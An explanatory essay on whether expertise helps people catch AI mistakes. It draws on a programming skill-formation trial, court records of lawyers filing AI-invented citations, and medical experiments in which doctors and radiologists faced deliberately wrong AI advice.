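Programmers learn to find errors partly by making them. Beginners who avoid this by using AI may never become good at checking its code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

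Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with the Trio library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and debugging.

In its summary of the trial, Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still a large gap. The gap was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

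More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and participants without AI did better at every level of experience. So the trial mainly tested experienced programmers learning something new, as they often do at work. Only four participants had three years' experience or less, so it is unclear whether the effect is larger for complete beginners.

How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of AI use.

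| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

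The first and last groups both had AI write their code, but the last group then asked how it worked, which took four or five more minutes. A measure like the one Daniotti and colleagues used would not distinguish between these groups. The people who relied on AI to check their code learned least, which matters for those who lack expertise and hope to make up for it by asking AI to review its own work.

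These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. A developer who uses Trio every day may catch up. But the researchers had told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, as employers often do, and many participants still took the time to ask for explanations. People under more pressure might learn even less.

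### Errors that need an expert

Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that people without a programming background can now get working software almost as often as programmers can. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group.

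This fits the idea that people can judge software when they know what it should do. Anyone who asks for a script to reconcile a company's accounts will notice if it crashes. An accountant may also notice if it mishandles a payment at the end of the month, an error that a professional programmer could easily miss.

The same accountant may not notice that the script keeps the bank password in a file that anyone in the company can open. The totals will be correct every month, so the accountant will have no reason to check the script. Poor design can also go unnoticed, for example if the script works for 200 transactions but becomes unusably slow with 200,000. To catch these errors before they do harm, the accountant needs a person or tool that checks for them.

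## Lawyers and court filings with invented citations

Checking whether a court case exists takes about a minute and no legal training, so lawyers ought to catch nearly every case that AI invents. Yet by November 2026, more than 800 court decisions had dealt with AI-fabricated material in lawyers' filings. In one American sample, nine in ten of the firms and offices involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Most law firms are small, so small firms could dominate the records without being any worse at checking. Their high share may therefore not be evidence that errors get through where oversight is weakest.

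### How an invented case reaches a judge

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in that case for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the penalty was $5,000, and the judge found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

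American lawyers cite an earlier decision by the parties' names and the volume and page of the book it was printed in. A language model can produce text in this form without looking anything up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, includes a Hawaii case in which a lawyer cited *Greenspan v. Greenspan* with volume and page numbers from two sets of law reports. No Hawaii case has that name, and the numbers belonged to other, real decisions.

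An invented case does no harm until someone files it. The Hawaii lawyer had delegated the brief to a freelance attorney and did not check the citation. In a Utah case, an unlicensed law clerk asked ChatGPT a question, and the two lawyers responsible filed the resulting petition without reviewing it. In Florida, one lawyer used AI for legal work for the first time, and a second signed the result without checking it.

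Some lawyers think the software has already checked its citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent cases in eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool thought that it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and that it checked its own citations. Any lawyer could have looked the cases up, so the problem was a lack of AI literacy rather than legal expertise.

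Opposing lawyers often find the invented cases, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). One Israeli judge found a quotation attributed to one of her own judgments that she had never written. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opponent's lawyer pointed out six invented cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had filed the brief replied with more invented cases, and the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

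In most of these cases, the lawyer missed the error, but an outside check caught it before the court relied on it. Outside checks can also fail. Bloomberg Government reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings after AI errors.

An invented case is also the easiest kind of legal error to catch. Hicks points out that a free search tool can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. In recent tests, even the best models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, an error that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would notice.

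Charlotin's database consists mostly of decisions about invented cases, which are easy to catch. Forty-seven of the 50 decisions listed for 13 to 26 January 2026 involved at least one. Yet *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying a few weeks later that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law. A lawyer who confirms that each case exists but doesn't read it can make such an error and never appear in the database.

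### What the database counts

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes as a judgement call. It does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

The database of hallucinations in court filings contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), while most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors. The self-represented share is hard to interpret without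 knowing how many filings self-represented litigants write.

An entry does not mean the court punished anyone. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 116 record a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and 158 record a payment of some kind. Many of the others record only a warning.

These numbers are small compared with the volume of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in the rate looking low. Many court cases end before anyone files a brief citing earlier decisions, and many briefs that cite them are written without AI, so the rate among AI-assisted briefs must be higher. Some errors also go unrecorded because nobody checks for them. In one Kansas case, the court warned a litigant without establishing whether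 the brief contained invented citations, and Charlotin's automated checker then found at least two.

The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that the decline was largely because AI tools had improved. The fourth-quarter figure is incomplete, since the quarter had more than five weeks left and new decisions take time to find. The third-quarter count was still above the quarterly average for 2025, which was at most about 235 because the database holds only about 940 cases from before 2026.

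If lawyers' use of AI kept growing during 2026, the rate of invented citations fell faster than the count. Better models and better checking could both have contributed. Judges may also have become less likely to write about a familiar problem, which would lower the count without reducing the errors.

### Whether small firms are over-represented

The main evidence on firm size comes from *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University. The paper covers 114 American decisions from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Pfefferkorn read the court orders to see who was at fault, then looked up the size of each firm. Some lawyers had no website, so a few of the classifications as solo practices are guesses.

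Some cases involved more than one firm, which brought the total to 129 firms and offices.

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The 90% at the top of this table is easy to misread on its own. Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* describes smaller firms as the most likely to face discipline over invented citations and notes that they made up a majority of such orders in 2025. That may or may not be more than their share of the profession, depending on whether we count firms or lawyers.

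Small firms look slightly better than average when the comparison is by number of firms. Above the Law's *Stat of the Week Small Law Is Huge* (2015) cites American Bar Association (ABA) data in which 95% of law firms have 20 lawyers or fewer, while 91% of the private firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had 25 or fewer. The article also says that 95% of lawyers in private practice work in firms with 20 or fewer lawyers, but this can't be right, because firms with more than 100 lawyers employ far more than 5% of lawyers in private practice.

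Solo practices are heavily under-represented on this measure. In *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, Carson and Park counted about 336,000 solo practitioners in 2005. Their count of lawyers in firms of two to five implies about 34,500 such firms. Another 262,000 lawyers worked in larger firms, which could have numbered at most about 44,000 because each had at least six lawyers. Solo practices therefore made up between 81% and 91% of all private practices, but only 51% of those in Pfefferkorn's sample.

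This mostly shows that a firm with 500 lawyers has more chances to make a mistake than a firm with one. Counting lawyers instead of firms corrects for that. The best recent figures come from the State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019), which surveyed 93,200 lawyers. The table leaves out lawyers outside private practice, including those in government offices.

| Size of practice | Share of firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | Share of California's lawyers in private practice | Ratio |
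|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 36% | 1.4 |
| 2–100 lawyers | 43% | 44% | 1.0 |
| More than 100 lawyers | 6% | 20% | 0.3 |

On these figures, a solo lawyer was about five times as likely to appear in the sample as a lawyer at a firm of more than 100. If large firms had appeared in proportion to their number of lawyers, the sample would have included about 25 of them instead of seven, and that gap is too large to explain by chance.

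California may not be typical, and the national figures give a smaller difference. Carson and Park put solo practitioners at 49% of private practice in 2005, so solo lawyers were hardly over-represented in these cases. The careers guide *Practice Environments*, citing the same series of reports, puts the share of lawyers in firms of more than 100 at 14%. With these base rates, a solo lawyer was about 2.7 times as likely to appear in these cases as a large-firm lawyer. The California and national figures are both old, but on either set, large-firm lawyers appear much less often than their share of the profession would suggest.

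That could have little to do with checking. Only people who file documents in court can appear in the database, and many lawyers at large firms work on mergers, taxes or contracts. Those who do litigate often share the work on a brief, while a solo lawyer with a busy courtroom practice may write dozens a year alone. If solo lawyers filed between 2.7 and five times as many briefs each, the whole difference would disappear. A count of briefs by firm size could settle this, but the database doesn't include one.

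The kind of case may matter too. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35, and small firms may do more work for plaintiffs. Five lawyers, all in solo or small practices, appeared more than once, including one with four cases in 30 days, but counting each of them once would barely change the shares.

### AI use at large and small law firms

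Greater use of AI can't explain why solo lawyers appeared so often, at least early in the period. The ABA Journal's *AI adoption is growing, but some are hesitant* reports that AI use in the ABA's 2024 technology survey was 46% at firms with 100 or more lawyers, 30% at firms with 10 to 49 and 18% among solo lawyers.

Small practices have since nearly caught up. According to Law360, 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms in Clio's 2026 survey used AI for legal work. The figure for mid-sized firms was 86% in another Clio report, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers*. LawNext reports that 69% of legal professionals surveyed by 8am, another legal software company, used generative AI at work in autumn 2025, up from 31% in the previous edition. Solo practitioners and people in firms of two to five lawyers made up 83% of the respondents.

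Both companies sell AI products, and 1,202 of Clio's nearly 3,000 respondents were already its customers, so the true figures for small practices may be lower. Still, changes in who answered probably don't explain all of the rise in 8am's figures between editions of its survey.

All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology to Bloomberg Law used AI tools made for lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). But not every lawyer at a firm necessarily uses them. Norton Rose Fulbright, one of the largest firms, said that 80% of its lawyers had adopted such tools.

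Law therefore offers some support for the claim about speed. If the surveys are comparable, AI use among solo lawyers roughly quadrupled in about two years, from 18% to 71%, while use at large firms, which started at 46%, could at most have roughly doubled. The result is less clear in percentage points, because solo lawyers gained 53 points and large firms could have gained up to 54.

These figures also make the lack of checking at small practices look worse. If lawyers used AI at the 2024 rates throughout the period Pfefferkorn studied, a solo lawyer who used AI was between seven and 13 times as likely to appear in the sample as a large-firm lawyer who did. That is probably too high, because most of the cases date from 2025, when small practices were catching up. With equal use, the range would be 2.7 to five times. Adoption rates also don't show how many briefs each lawyer wrote with AI.

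### Policies, training and second readers

Large firms have more formal oversight. In Clio's survey, 57% of solo practitioners and 55% of small firms had no AI policy, while over three-quarters of firms with more than 200 employees had one. In 8am's survey of mostly small practices, only 9% of respondents said their firm had a written policy that it enforced, and 54% said it offered no training on responsible AI use and had no plans to. Firms with more than 500 lawyers that answered Bloomberg Law's question reported that an average of 78% of their lawyers had completed AI training.

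A solo lawyer has little reason to write a policy that no one else will read, but having no colleague to check the work probably matters more. At a large firm, a junior lawyer may draft a brief, a senior lawyer may revise it, and an assistant may check the citations, so several people have a chance to catch an invented case. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff at small offices, which leave their lawyers less time to check anything.

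But a second reader helps only if that person reads the citations. Two lawyers were responsible for each of the Utah and Florida filings. In Delaware's federal court, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, which the court itself discovered. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge fined only two of them, after the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute.

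Policies and training can also fail. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 13 November 2026, the lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief were not real and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the cases had decided. Because the cases were real, searching for their names would not have revealed the error.

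The court did not punish the firm, which had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself. He presumably had as much AI literacy as anyone at the firm, and he knew which passages to check. As Brinsa observes, someone still had to open the decisions and compare them with the argument.

Other large organisations have made similar mistakes. Pfefferkorn's sample includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the United States, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for documents full of errors, Bloomberg Government reports. In Britain, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). These examples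 show that resources and reputation are not enough to prevent the error, though they don't show that large organisations err as often as small ones.

### Whether sanctions give lawyers a reason to check

Vaquill puts the median payment at only $3,000 among the American lawyer entries that include one, although the largest was $110,204. About 27% of the recorded lawyer cases led to a payment, so at the median amount, a decision about invented citations costs the lawyer about $800 on average. Suppose checking all 20 citations in a brief takes 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $100. A lawyer who cared only about that money would have reason to check if the chance of such a decision were above about 12%. The fine alone is a weak incentive for a lawyer who thinks AI seldom invents cases, or that nobody will notice.

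Other penalties can be much heavier. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. In Georgia, a judge ordered a lawyer to attach a statement to every future filing in that court, swearing to have personally checked each citation and quotation.

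Clients may suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony rather than a legal source. The state's highest court fined the lawyer, but the client appealing the conviction had far more at stake.

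The largest payments often go to the opponents who found the errors. The New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use, and in Illinois a firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered the fake citations. Such orders shift some of the cost back to whoever caused it. They also reward opponents for checking, so opponents should catch a larger share of invented citations.

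Many lawyers in the sample seem not to have weighed these risks. Pfefferkorn found that they often did not understand that AI could produce inaccurate results. That excuse was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now, and Bloomberg Government reports that judges have grown more willing to impose large penalties as knowledge of the problem spreads.

### What explains the concentration in small practices

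Since greater use is an unlikely cause, the choice of tool is an obvious possibility. Law360 reports that most small firms in Clio's survey relied on general tools such as ChatGPT, and suggests this could be why so many get into trouble. Clio sells a specialised alternative, so its warnings about general tools deserve some caution. In Pfefferkorn's sample, ChatGPT featured in 18 of the 34 cases in which the tool was known. In Vaquill's larger count, courts or lawyers named a tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model.

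But products sold to lawyers appeared in roughly 30 to 40 of the same 117 entries, so paying for one doesn't remove the risk. The records don't show whether it reduces the risk, because they don't include how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool. Lawyers may also be more willing to name the tool when it comes from a respected legal publisher. In a California case, the lawyers told the court that the seller of their tool had advertised "hallucination-free legal citations".

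Small firms' errors might also be easier for others to detect. A solo lawyer who sues a large company may face a well-staffed firm that looks up every citation and can ask the court to make the solo lawyer pay for the time. An invented case in the large firm's reply might escape notice because the solo lawyer has less time to check. Large firms may also be quicker to find and withdraw a bad filing, perhaps before a judge writes the kind of decision that Charlotin records. But large firms often face each other in cases with enough money at stake to justify checking everything. The records can't show which effect is stronger.

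Weaker checking is still a likely cause. Solo lawyers have no colleague to read their drafts and less time to reread them, and the cases show that checking failed. The firm-size figures alone can't establish how much weaker checking matters, because solo lawyers may also file more briefs. If they file three times as many as large-firm lawyers, their risk per brief is no higher than a large-firm lawyer's under the national base rates, but about 1.7 times as high under the California ones.

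## Whether expertise protects people from wrong AI advice

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people check AI output more directly than court records do. Most of these experiments involve doctors, and they generally find that experienced doctors accept fewer wrong suggestions than beginners but still accept many. In the best-known experiment, even the most experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI was wrong.

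### Why people accept wrong advice

Expertise protects people better against one form of automation bias, accepting wrong advice (an error of commission), than against the other, overlooking a problem that the system missed (an error of omission). Suppose a radiologist is examining a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, with software that marks suspicious areas. Her training prepared her to judge a spot that the software has wrongly marked, but it can't help her recognise a tumour that the software missed unless she also looks where nothing is marked.

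AI may make people search less. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on other things. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an eye-tracking study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking possible growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov think this suggests the doctors were waiting for the markings instead of searching for themselves.

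Rare errors are also harder to stay alert for. A doctor who checks 20 AI answers a day will come across an error most days if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but only about once every ten working weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

Deferring to AI can also be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A doctor gets it right with probability p, the AI gets it right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

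q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

| Doctor's accuracy alone | Chance the AI is right in a disagreement, if its accuracy is 70% | The same, if its accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 93% |
| 80% | 37% | 83% |
| 95% | 11% | 50% |

A doctor who is right 80% of the time should usually overrule an AI that is less accurate than she is and defer to one that is more accurate. If she always defers to an AI that is right 95% of the time, her accuracy rises to 95%, but she catches none of its errors, so a low catch rate doesn't prove carelessness. To be more accurate than the AI alone, she has to be able to tell when they disagree because the AI is wrong.

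### Experienced and inexperienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that were supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

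Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence, that when AI suggestions were correct, inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Moderate experience therefore gave hardly any protection. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America it was surprising that the AI misled even highly experienced radiologists.

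Three other experiments also recorded how people did without AI. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong. For the brain scans, it shows the share of cases that readers rated as at least slightly suspicious when there was no aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Task | Least experienced, no AI | Most experienced, no AI | Least experienced, wrong AI | Most experienced, wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
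| Mammograms | Not measured | Not measured | 80% | 55% |
| Photographs of eardrums | 65% | 44% | 83% | 64% |
| X-rays of arms and hands | 41% | 31% | 51% | 36% |
| Brain scans | 37% | 37% | 77% | 37% |

In the largest experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish doctors and medical students made diagnoses from 21 eardrum photographs, first without AI and then with made-up AI diagnoses, three of which were wrong. On those three photographs, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among students and by 20 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The experienced doctors were still more accurate than the students after seeing the wrong advice, mainly because they had been more accurate to begin with.

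A fairer measure is how often people abandoned a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Students did so about 58% of the time, and the most experienced doctors about 47%. These percentages come from the ratios of abandoned to kept right answers that Hedman and colleagues report, which were 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. Because the doctors' ratio was below 1, the researchers conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead them, but it means only that they kept more right answers than they abandoned.

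When the experienced doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 48% for students. So they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, not just more stubborn.

The AI's advice may not have caused every change of mind. Even when the AI agreed with their correct first answer, participants switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, presumably because they saw the photograph differently the second time. The three photographs with wrong AI diagnoses were also harder than the rest, so participants may have been less sure of their first answers and more willing to change them.

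*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a real AI model that did well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among student radiographers and by 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. Students also changed their minds more often after seeing the AI's output (33% of the time, against 19% for qualified radiographers). Each participant saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone, and the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

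Experience made the most difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False alarms from the AI made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of healthy scans but had no overall effect on very experienced readers. But the experiment had only nine readers, and each experience group gave 30 ratings of these scans.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an even smaller study, tested software that highlights signs of autism in children's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. These percentages can mislead because they come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians were right less often (56%) when the software was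 right, which is probably due to chance.

### Why some studies report 7% and others about half

In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

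These rates are much lower than the 47% for experienced doctors in the eardrum experiment, but they are shares of all cases, while the 47% covers only cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. In most cases, the AI is right or the expert is already wrong, so wrong advice has no correct judgement to overturn. Across all participants in the eardrum experiment, wrong advice overturned 174 correct answers, which is 3% of all 5,439 answers but 54% of the 322 cases in which a participant was right and the AI was wrong.

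The 54% is the better measure of whether expertise protects people, because it shows how well they resisted wrong advice. The 3% is still useful as a measure of how much harm the advice did overall, which depends on how often the AI was wrong.

The pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided judgements. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the pathologists gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates. Averaging two estimates is often a good strategy, and AI did improve the pathologists' accuracy overall. But when the AI's number is badly wrong, averaging makes a good estimate worse, even if the expert never fully accepts that number.

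### Wrong answers that seem to have a source

Chatbots can support their answers with citations, which should make their errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, nearly all of whom had completed specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with passages from medical textbooks and guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

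Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When CORA contradicted a right answer with a wrong one, they kept their own answer 65% of the time, more often than the experienced doctors did in the eardrum experiment.

The citations made a large difference to whether physicians kept their own right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. When they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, they kept their own 23 of 25 times (92%). When they judged that at least one passage did support it, they kept their own only 8 of 23 times (34.8%). No passage could really have supported a wrong answer, though it might be about the right disease or drug without settling the question. These physicians were reading about their own specialty, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still saw support that wasn't there in nearly half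 of these cases.

The citations may not have caused the change of mind. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see the citations as supporting it. An experiment that randomly assigned good, irrelevant or no citations could test whether the citations themselves change minds. There were only 48 of these decisions, although the gap between 92% and 35% is too large to be just chance.

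Physicians at every level of experience became more accurate with CORA. Chanda and colleagues do not report how well physicians at each level resisted wrong answers, and with so few cases, such a breakdown would show little. The study suggests that domain expertise is not enough to make citations a reliable check, but it does not show whether ten years of practice help more than two.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

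*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, 34 of which considered expertise. Of the 11 that looked at whether experts were less swayed by AI recommendations, four found that they were and seven found no clear relation.

Most of these studies measured how often clinicians agreed with AI, whether or not it was right, so the apparent conflict with the experiments above may not be real. A doctor who rejects every recommendation avoids the wrong ones but also loses the benefit of the right ones. An expert who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice might agree with the AI as often as a beginner who does the reverse. Jackson and colleagues mention two studies that compared how experts and non-experts responded to wrong advice specifically, and in both, the experts were less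 likely to follow it.

Many studies are also too small to detect a modest difference. In the eardrum experiment, beginners abandoned 58% of their right answers when AI contradicted them, and experts abandoned 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, a study would need about 320 such decisions from each group. Chanda and colleagues had 48 altogether. A finding of no clear relation is therefore weak evidence that expertise makes no difference. The review covered only studies with at least 30 participants, so it excluded the experiments on mammograms, brain scans and pathology.

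AI improved overall accuracy about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six, and more for experts in two. Non-experts make more errors that AI can correct, so they can gain more from it even if they are worse at noticing when it is wrong.

Experts can also be too sceptical. Four of five studies in the review found that they trusted AI less or considered it less helpful. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning (76% with it, 74% without). The model scored 92% by itself, so the physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

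### Whether knowing about AI helps

AI literacy can give a doctor a reason to check a fluent answer, but the doctor needs medical knowledge to recognise that a diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what AI can do, how to prompt it and how to evaluate its output. In 2025, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the original advice. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

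The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, and only three of them had errors in the advice. If the errors had no effect on the other cases, they lowered scores on those three by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

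The 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to wrong AI advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped because everyone had taken the course. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. In others, people who knew more about AI performed no better with it, or performed worse.

A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security scenario, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most background. One explanation is that people who have used AI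 a few times have mostly seen it succeed, while people who know it better have also seen it fail.

That result describes the general public, and the researchers could not randomly assign people a background in AI. It also differs from the finding by Tully and colleagues that the less people know about AI, the keener they are to use it. The two results could both be right, because being keen to use AI is different from accepting its answer when it contradicts your own.

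A doctor can't tell which of six answers is wrong just from knowing how AI generally fails. Help evaluating the specific answer may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which a nudge of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice.

### Whether using AI erodes expertise

If people lose skill by relying on AI, their expertise will protect them less from its errors as they use it more. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done before AI was introduced with those done without it afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones,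 according to Sánchez.

In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that they had expected this experience to protect them. They also said the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could mean that the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but we would also expect it if some centres had been lucky in the first period and then returned to their usual rates.

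The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues say it was designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions. Van de Sande and colleagues agree that skills may shift but argue that this is not necessarily harmful, because doctors may use the attention they save to examine the bowel more completely. They suggest regular practice with the AI turned off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

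Another objection, from an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, is that the study still indicates that AI finds more cancers overall, so some people might not care if doctors find fewer without it. The loss would matter most when the system is unavailable or misses something, because the patient then depends on the doctor's own search.

Later research has not confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

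| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

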